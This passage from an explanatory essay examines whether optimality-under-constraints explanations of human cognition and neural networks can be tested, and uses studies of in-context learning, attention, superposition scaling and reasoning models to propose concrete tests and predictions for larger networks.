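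They admitted that in practice researchers often have to estimate constraints by fitting, which makes the theories hard to refute. Traditional rational models already let a theorist adjust the prior, the data and the utility function, and resource-rational analysis adds the available resources and their costs. Lieder and Griffiths saw this as an advantage, since resources and costs may explain how people differ with age or mental illness. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who support the approach, warned that the freedom to specify costs could reduce the approach's benefits unless theorists also develop a theory of how costly mental effort feels.

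Lieder and Griffiths also replied that they use optimality as a method for finding models and do not claim that people are optimal. Success would show that the method is useful, not that people are optimal. A method can't be false, so this reply avoids the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, but it also weakens the explanation. If optimality only helped a researcher find a model, the model's success may show how people think, but not that they think that way because it makes the best use of their resources.

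The method's usefulness is also hard to judge if researchers publish only their successes. Lieder and Griffiths thought such selective publication was plausible, though they had seen no evidence of it. Researchers have published at least some failures, such as the finding that people gather too much evidence about moving dots.

### Accepting that optimality can't be false

In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the optimality assumption is unfalsifiable. On this account, any psychological factor that worsens performance in a given environment counts as a constraint, so every person is optimal under their constraints by definition. Only claims about which constraints a person has can be false.

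Fleig-Goldstein argues that theorists should begin with theories that posit the fewest constraints, because these are the easiest to refute. Curve fitting is similar. Suppose a fungus grows with sunlight according to a quadratic law. Enough measurements will rule out a straight line, but they can never rule out a cubic law whose extra term is tiny. The claim that someone's only constraint is a small memory is refuted if they do worse than the best strategy with that memory. The claim that they also have a further constraint can't be refuted in this way, because that constraint might affect their performance only on a harder task.

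A researcher who assumes too many constraints may never discover the mistake. If the researcher drops a constraint for lack of evidence, it may turn out to be real. Fleig-Goldstein uses theorems from learning theory to argue that adding constraints only when the data require them avoids both problems in the long run.

This is a reason to test theories in a certain order, but it applies only when one theory has all the constraints of the other and at least one more. It gives no order for a theory that limits only memory and one that limits only energy. It also requires theorists to know the best strategy under each set of constraints, since otherwise they can't tell when someone falls short of it.

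Fleig-Goldstein also defines constraints very broadly. One example is drawing too few samples given the energy available. Lieder and Griffiths would call this a failure to be resource-rational, but under Fleig-Goldstein's definition it is another constraint, so we learn nothing about a person by calling them optimal. To keep the constraints themselves informative, Fleig-Goldstein requires each to describe the conditions under which performance breaks down, such as lists above a certain length, and not just the mistake.

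In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) compares constrained-optimality explanation to the study of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law and looked for an unknown body, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Cognitive scientists could likewise keep the assumption of optimality and look for an unknown constraint. The new constraint must also improve predictions elsewhere, or the explanation is ad hoc.

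One example is how people learn categories, such as which insects sting. An ideal learner would consider every possible way of grouping the insects seen so far. Sanborn and colleagues found that people behave more like a learner that keeps only one grouping at a time, chosen at random according to its probability. This explains why the order of the examples affects people's answers. But in simulations by the philosopher Thomas Icard, a learner that kept ten groupings did better than one that kept fewer. If people are still optimal, the resources needed to keep extra groupings must outweigh the benefit. Icard calculated that a second grouping would be worth keeping only if the penalty for the resources it used were less than 1–2% of the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

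Icard inferred a cost by assuming optimality. Fleig-Goldstein says that using such costs to improve predictions elsewhere is a challenge for future research. Until someone does this, the cost is a fitted parameter.

Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody found Vulcan, and Newton's law turned out to be not quite right. A telescope could show whether a proposed planet existed, just as an independent measurement could show whether a proposed mental limit is real. Fleig-Goldstein's list of possible reasons for a mismatch sensibly includes the optimality assumption being wrong, but this conflicts with the other paper's definition, under which the assumption can't be wrong.

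### What theorists can still choose for networks

Engineers choose a network's depth, width and context length, so nobody has to infer them from its behaviour. This removes much of the uncertainty that worried the psychologists, but theorists still have several choices to make.

- **Goal and data.** Researchers know both in small experiments, but not the data distribution of a large language model.
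- **Cost.** A theorist may limit the sum of squared weights, the largest weight or the length of a program, and each can favour a different solution.
- **Candidates.** A theorist may consider every function the architecture can compute or only a few.
- **Fitted parameters.** Some quantities may come from the trained network.
- **Training.** A theorist may assume that training reaches the optimum or may treat its progress as a further constraint.

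The largest-margin account of modular addition, the constrained-belief account of attention and the loss–complexity account of in-context learning differ in how much they leave unspecified. In all three cases, the experimenters knew the goal and the data.

| | Largest margin | Constrained beliefs | Loss and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or cost | Weight norm, in a form that suits the proof | What attention can read from each earlier token | Size of a compressed program, raised to a fitted power |
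| Candidates | Every setting of the weights | One formula | Two predictors |
| Fitted parameters | None | One attention weight for each earlier position | Three for each of 72 maps |
| Training | Assumed to reach the optimum | Not explained | Assumed to follow a power law |

The margin account is the hardest to adjust to fit known results, and its main free choice is the norm. Its prediction of the exact size of the margin was new, but Morwani and colleagues already knew that trained networks used waves.

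Piotrowski and colleagues adopted their formula partly because they saw that attention in the trained networks fell by a factor of roughly 1 − 3x per step, which encouraged them to assume that attention carries out the constrained update. They also assumed that a linear map connects the activations to the beliefs. The formula doesn't specify how much attention each token gets from the next position, so that number comes from the network.

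The formula still rules out many attention patterns. A sequence of ten tokens has 45 attention weights on earlier tokens, and once nine of them are known, the formula gives the other 36. For example, if x is 0.15 and a token gets a weight of 0.40 from the next position, it should get 0.22 from the second position after it and 0.12 from the third. Piotrowski and colleagues note that the details don't hold when the first layer has many heads, and they leave open why gradient descent arrives at this solution.

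The loss–complexity account gives the theorist the most freedom because it has 216 fitted values across the 72 maps and two candidates that the researchers chose themselves.

This account also resembles Fleig-Goldstein's approach. Raventós and colleagues called some transformers non-Bayesian because they generalised even though memorising would have lowered the training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* argues that we should instead ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Generalising becomes optimal if the preference for simplicity is strong enough. But a suitable prior can make many predictors optimal, so the account is informative only if it restricts the prior, which it does by measuring complexity separately and using the same three values throughout a map.

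The number of free choices in a theory is only a rough guide to how much it can fit. In the urn problem, a single adjustable penalty can fit any degree of under-reaction. The loss–complexity equation has three adjustable values, but if memorising has the lower loss, the equation cannot produce a network that memorises first and generalises later with any values its derivation allows. Observations have also contradicted parts of it, as when Gibson and colleagues slowed one circuit.

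Other failures would be harder to recognise. With many tasks, the predicted switch to memorising can come so late that a network still generalising at the end of training is no evidence against the equation. A better test would use few enough tasks that the predicted switch comes well before training ends.

### Vague constraints and complete ones

A theorist could try to remove the remaining freedom by specifying the constraint completely, including the exact architecture and numerical precision, but would then have to find the optimum. Even a network with only 1,000 eight-bit weights has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible settings, far too many to check. Algebra can find the optimum for a single layer of linear attention, but for most architectures the only practical way to look for the best weights is to train the network. If the theorist then uses the trained network as the prediction, the prediction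 can't be tested, because it is the same network the account is supposed to explain.

Elhage and colleagues trained many copies and kept the one with the lowest loss. This helps a little, because it shows that every run with a higher loss was not optimal, but the best run may not be optimal either. Repeated training can therefore refute a claim of optimality but can't confirm it.

The more precisely theorists describe a real network, the harder it is to calculate what it should do. A vaguer constraint, such as a limited weight norm, makes the mathematics easier, but the theorist must then decide which norm to use and which details of the network to ignore. The theorist can make these decisions after seeing the results, a freedom Rahnev objected to.

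There are some ways around this dilemma. Checking that a solution is optimal can be easier than finding it, as with Morwani and colleagues' certificate. Theorists can also derive conditions that every optimum must meet, such as Scherlis and colleagues' equal-savings rule for dividing capacity among features.

Another option is to predict the effect of changing a constraint without calculating the whole optimum. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out that some versions of Mess3 require a second attention head, so they could predict that a one-head network would do worse on those versions without knowing what the best one-head network was.

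### A test that could fail

For a fair test, the theorist should fix the goal, data and constraint before training and fit nothing to the trained network. The test should use an architecture that played no part in developing the theory, and a named rival account should predict a different result.

The layer of linear attention that estimates a hidden slope can illustrate such a test. With three examples, the best step size is 0.6 and the expected squared error is 0.4. Now suppose an engineer changes the layer so that it receives only the sign of each example's input, while the answers and the new input remain exact. By the same argument as before, its best estimate of the slope has the form

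(η/n)·Σ sign(xᵢ)·yᵢ.

Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, this equals η·w times the average absolute value of the inputs. With three examples, the best η is about 1.05, which gives an expected error of 0.16. So the theory predicts that giving the layer less information will cut its error by more than half. The original layer depends on the average of the squared inputs, which varies much more between sequences than the average absolute value, so no single step size works as well across sequences.

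One possible rival account is that training makes the layer's estimates right on average, in which case the step size would be 1.25 and the error 0.19. Another is that less precise inputs always make a layer worse, so the error should rise above 0.4. The first two accounts also predict the answers to individual prompts. In the table, the true slope is 2.

| | Step size | Expected error | Estimate for inputs 1, −2, 1 | Estimate for inputs 0.5, −0.5, 1 |
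|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs, best layer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Signs only, best layer | 1.05 | 0.16 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Signs only, right on average | 1.25 | 0.19 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The wrong estimates are the most useful evidence. Fleig-Goldstein points out that two students who give the same wrong answer in an exam are more likely to have cheated than two who give the same right one. Similarly, many methods would find a slope of 2, but few would give 2.8 for the first prompt and 1.4 for the second.

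The direction of a failure would also help identify what went wrong. If the trained layer's error were clearly above 0.16, training would not have reached the optimum, and the optimality explanation would be wrong for that layer. If the error were clearly below 0.16, the theorist would have misdescribed the constraint or made a mistake in the algebra. In either case, the theorist could propose a new constraint but would need to test it on another architecture.

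This test is probably too easy. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow finds the best layer in a very similar case, so success would mainly confirm the algebra. A test of the constrained belief equation is more likely to fail, because nobody has proved that the equation describes the best use of attention. In Mess3, every token's influence fades at a single rate. Suppose that in another process, part of each token's influence is multiplied by 0.8 at each step and the rest by 0.3. A single head can't match both rates, because it multiplies everything it reads from a token by the same weight. The equation predicts the combined output of two heads, up to a linear map.

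The rival could be the best linear predictor based on recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues found in their one-layer transformer. That predictor accounts for overlap in the evidence from neighbouring tokens, while the constrained equation adds the evidence in full. The experimenter could calculate both sets of weights from the process before training and choose a process for which they clearly differ.

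## Predicting larger networks by relaxing the constraints

If a resource limit causes some behaviour, relaxing that constraint should change the behaviour by an amount that a theorist can calculate beforehand. The theorist recomputes the optimum with a larger resource budget, without refitting anything to the new network. Engineers relax constraints whenever they build a larger model, so each new model can test the explanations of earlier ones.

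### What should fade and what should stay

The capacity gap should shrink as the budget grows, along with any behaviour it causes. If the Bayes-optimal predictor shows the same behaviour as the network, that behaviour comes from the objective and the data, so extra capacity should not remove it.

Linear regression with one slope and ten examples shows both kinds. A single layer of linear attention underestimates the slope by a sixth on average because it can't divide by the average squared input. If the answers contain noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor underestimates the slope too, because a steep apparent slope may be partly due to noise. The table shows how far, on average, the best estimates fall below the true slope for networks that can take different numbers of gradient steps.

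| | One step | Two steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Noise with a variance of 1 | 23% | 14% | 11% |

Without noise, the limit causes the whole shortfall, so the shortfall should disappear as the network gets deeper. With noise, it should level off at 11%.

A larger budget can't raise the optimal loss, because a larger network can leave its extra layers or neurons unused. If a larger network has a higher training loss than a smaller one, it must have a larger training gap.

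### Adding layers

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on noise-free regression with eight slopes. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of textbook methods on prompts with fewer than eight examples, where many sets of slopes fit perfectly and the methods disagree.

| Layers | Closest method |
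|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Here least squares picks the smallest slopes that fit the examples exactly, which is Bayes-optimal without noise. Ridge regression makes the slopes even smaller, so the shortfall in the networks with two to four layers was the kind that should fade with depth, and it did. When the researchers added noise, a large transformer matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal amount of shrinkage at every noise level they tried, so the shrinkage that comes from the data remained.

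Akyürek and colleagues chose the closest method from a short list after training, rather than calculating the best function for each depth. Their list included one full gradient step but not several. A few gradient steps behave much like ridge regression, because both shrink the estimates most in directions where the inputs vary least. The middle group of networks may therefore have been taking gradient steps.

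Bordelon and colleagues later did the calculation for linear attention. With 32-dimensional inputs, the final loss of each trained network closely matched the loss from taking as many gradient steps as the network had layers, using the best step size. Their theory also predicts that depth should not help when prompts are very long and the inputs vary in the same way in every sequence, because one layer already reaches the lowest possible loss. In their simulations of this case, deeper networks did no better, even after very long training. This is a stricter test than predicting an improvement, since almost any account would lead us to expect larger networks to do better.

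It is harder to extrapolate width from theorists' proofs. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression needs a width that grows with the square of the number of slopes, but their trained transformers came close to ridge regression with widths of only 16 for eight slopes and 32 for sixteen. A theorist who relied on this construction would have overestimated the width needed, just as one who relied on Merrill and Sabharwal's would have underestimated how many shuffles a deep transformer could track.

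### Adding width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) predicts how quickly loss should fall as a network gets wider. It starts from Elhage and colleagues' toy model, in which features share dimensions.

1. When one feature is active, the reading for another is wrong by roughly the overlap between their directions.
2. The loss depends on the square of this error.
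3. When many more directions than dimensions have to fit into a space of width m, their average squared overlap is about 1/m.

The loss from sharing should therefore halve each time the width doubles. This does not depend on exactly how common each feature is, unless a few features are far more common than the rest.

A network whose features share no dimensions should improve differently, because it represents only the m most common features and its loss depends on the total frequency of the rest. If the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2 and the list is very long, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. Liu and colleagues confirmed both patterns in toy networks, using the weight penalty to control how much the features shared dimensions.

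Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The part of the loss that depended on width m fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width removed about 47% of it instead of the predicted 50%. They suggest that the rest of the loss, which would remain even at infinite width, reflects uncertainty in language itself.

The predicted exponent comes from geometry and has no fitted parameter, but the match is weak evidence that training finds the best arrangement of features, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, the average is 0.00100 for random directions and 0.00098 for the best possible arrangement. The loss would fall at almost the same rate either way. The larger models in these families were also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect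 of width.

### Spending more tokens

A model that reasons before it answers can spend more tokens on harder problems. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) studied whether models also change their strategy. Each problem was a series of trials, each giving the values of 3 to 16 variables and an output. Two of the variables determined the output through a known logical rule, and the model had to identify them. It could test one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and rule out pairs that didn't fit. The researchers call these strategies permutation and elimination, respectively.

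The number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with 16. DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly used permutation when there were few variables and increasingly used elimination when there were more. Both instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason showed this pattern. The researchers conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any explicit reward for saving computation.

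The shift was weaker when the rule was XOR, and the Qwen models hardly ever used elimination for it. Memory offers a better explanation than Hu and colleagues' claim that XOR trials rule out pairs slowly. If half of 16 variables are 1 in each trial, an XOR trial rules out about 60 of the 120 pairs on average, compared with 43 for an AND trial. But when an AND rule gives 1, every variable that was 0 drops out, leaving only eight names to remember. A single XOR trial rules out no individual variable, so the model has to keep track of pairs.

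The researchers did not calculate the best strategy, so the study does not show that the models chose it. They inferred how demanding elimination was from the models' choices, as Icard did for extra groupings in people. Their best statistical model explained little of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16), and the language model's strategy labels matched human labels only 86% of the time. The researchers also made the problems harder instead of changing the number of tokens available. To test the relaxation argument, researchers could set several token limits and predict the number of variables at which models change strategy under each.

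Models can also use many more tokens without doing better. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. They defined a model's counting capacity as the number of items up to which it usually gave the exact count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median capacity unchanged, although some models improved or worsened a lot.

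Answering directly would be the better policy for a typical model on this task if each token carried a penalty. But if training imposed no such penalty, long reasoning was not a failure to optimise.

Reasoning did help with other tasks. Three models could follow chains of pointers and similar sequences several times longer than the lists they could count. Dai and Fan explain that a model can write down a running value and find it again if the value has a name. When a list's items are identical, nothing marks where in the list a written count belongs.

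Longer context windows made little difference either. Across release years, the median context window grew about 80-fold, while the median counting capacity grew only 1.6-fold. Context length therefore did not limit counting, but the actual limit is less clear. In six open models, a linear probe of the early layers still gave higher readings for longer lists after the models had begun to miscount. In the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose. The later layers may lack the capacity to use the early layers' information about list length, or training may not have taught them to.

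### Sensitivity to likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied an effect of the training objective. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so the researchers expected the models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

They explained this with Bayes' rule, treating an answer's overall probability as the prior. In a simple cipher, only one sentence could have produced the coded text. A perfect decoder would rule out the others, so their prior probabilities would not matter. An imperfect decoder cannot rule out several sentences, so it tends to output a common one.

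Suppose a wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common as the right one. If a network's reading of the cipher favours the right sentence by 100 to 1, the network still favours the wrong one by 10 to 1 overall. If a better network's reading favours the right sentence by 100,000 to 1, that network favours the right one by 100 to 1 overall. Both networks have the same preference for common sentences. The objective produces this preference, which causes errors only when the network reads the cipher poorly. We should therefore expect a network with more capacity to keep the preference but make fewer errors.

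A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. One task was to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet.

| | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Unlikely sentences | 13% | 47% |

Accuracy rose for both likely and unlikely sentences, but a gap remained. The odds of success were about 7 times as high for likely sentences as for unlikely ones with GPT-4, and about 13 times as high with o1-preview.

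GPT-4 also did better on common tasks, such as a shift of 13, than on equally simple rare ones, such as a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in Internet text. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare tasks. It did better on the common ones when the researchers made the tests harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began with the same letter. It also used far more tokens for the rare versions of two tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly the same.

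Some of these errors don't come from a lack of capacity. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to write prompts that set out a procedure. These prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, although GPT-4o got worse. The prompts didn't change the models' weights, so the models that improved already had the capacity to do better.

Newer models have largely overcome the failure Ku and colleagues describe, in which GPT-4 could usually count 30 letters but not 29. The models Dai and Fan tested, including several from 2026, gave the exact count at nearly every length up to their capacity. Beyond that length, many of their wrong answers were round numbers. The argument from Bayes' rule predicts this if the preference for common numbers remains but matters only when the count is unreliable. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is indirect.

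Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked for such preferences by giving small Gemma and Llama models strings of random letters and asking which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model clearly favoured some. The favoured shifts differed between models, so the frequency of each shift in ordinary text is unlikely to fully explain the preferences.

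The claim in "Embers of Autoregression" is hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues argue only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they count any setting with the predicted difference as support, even if models do perfectly in other settings. If a new model shows no difference, a harder test might still reveal one. Researchers could test a stricter version by measuring how strongly a model prefers common sentences and how accurately it reads the cipher, then using both to predict its error rate on new sentences.

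### Loosening several limits at once

A new language model usually differs from the previous one in width, depth, context length and training all at once. In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, the effect on the loss depends on which limits change. For one choice of regression data, the loss has a width term proportional to 1/N² and a depth term proportional to 1/L, where N is the width and L is the number of layers.

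Suppose the width and depth terms are both 0.01. Making the network ten times as wide takes 100 times as much compute and lowers their total from 0.02 to 0.0101, because the depth term doesn't change. Doubling the depth and adding 41% to the width takes only four times as much compute and lowers the total to 0.01. When the researchers increased only width or only depth in simulations, the loss levelled off as predicted, whereas a theorist who considered only width would have expected it to keep falling.

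Training can become the next limit. For the same data, the loss also has a term proportional to 1/t^(1/3), where t is the number of training steps, so halving that term takes eight times as many steps. Halving all the terms, including the one for context length, takes 64 times as much compute. These figures depend on how the network represents its attention weights. If the attention matrices are trained separately, halving the training term takes about 2.6 times as many steps. On other tasks, such as learning a parity of many bits, training may fail long before capacity runs out.

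Most of the precise results, including the fall in the complexity exponent with width in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, come from small networks. Liu and colleagues tested much larger models. Models with up to about 70 billion weights grew partly by getting wider, but from 70 billion to 700 billion they seem to have grown mainly by getting deeper. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the pattern to change as depth becomes an important limit, but they have not derived how quickly the loss should fall as depth increases.

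Researchers could test the width prediction more cleanly by training language models that differ only in width, each until its loss stops falling. As width grows, the final loss should approach a level set by depth and by the uncertainty of language, and the part above that level should halve each time width doubles.
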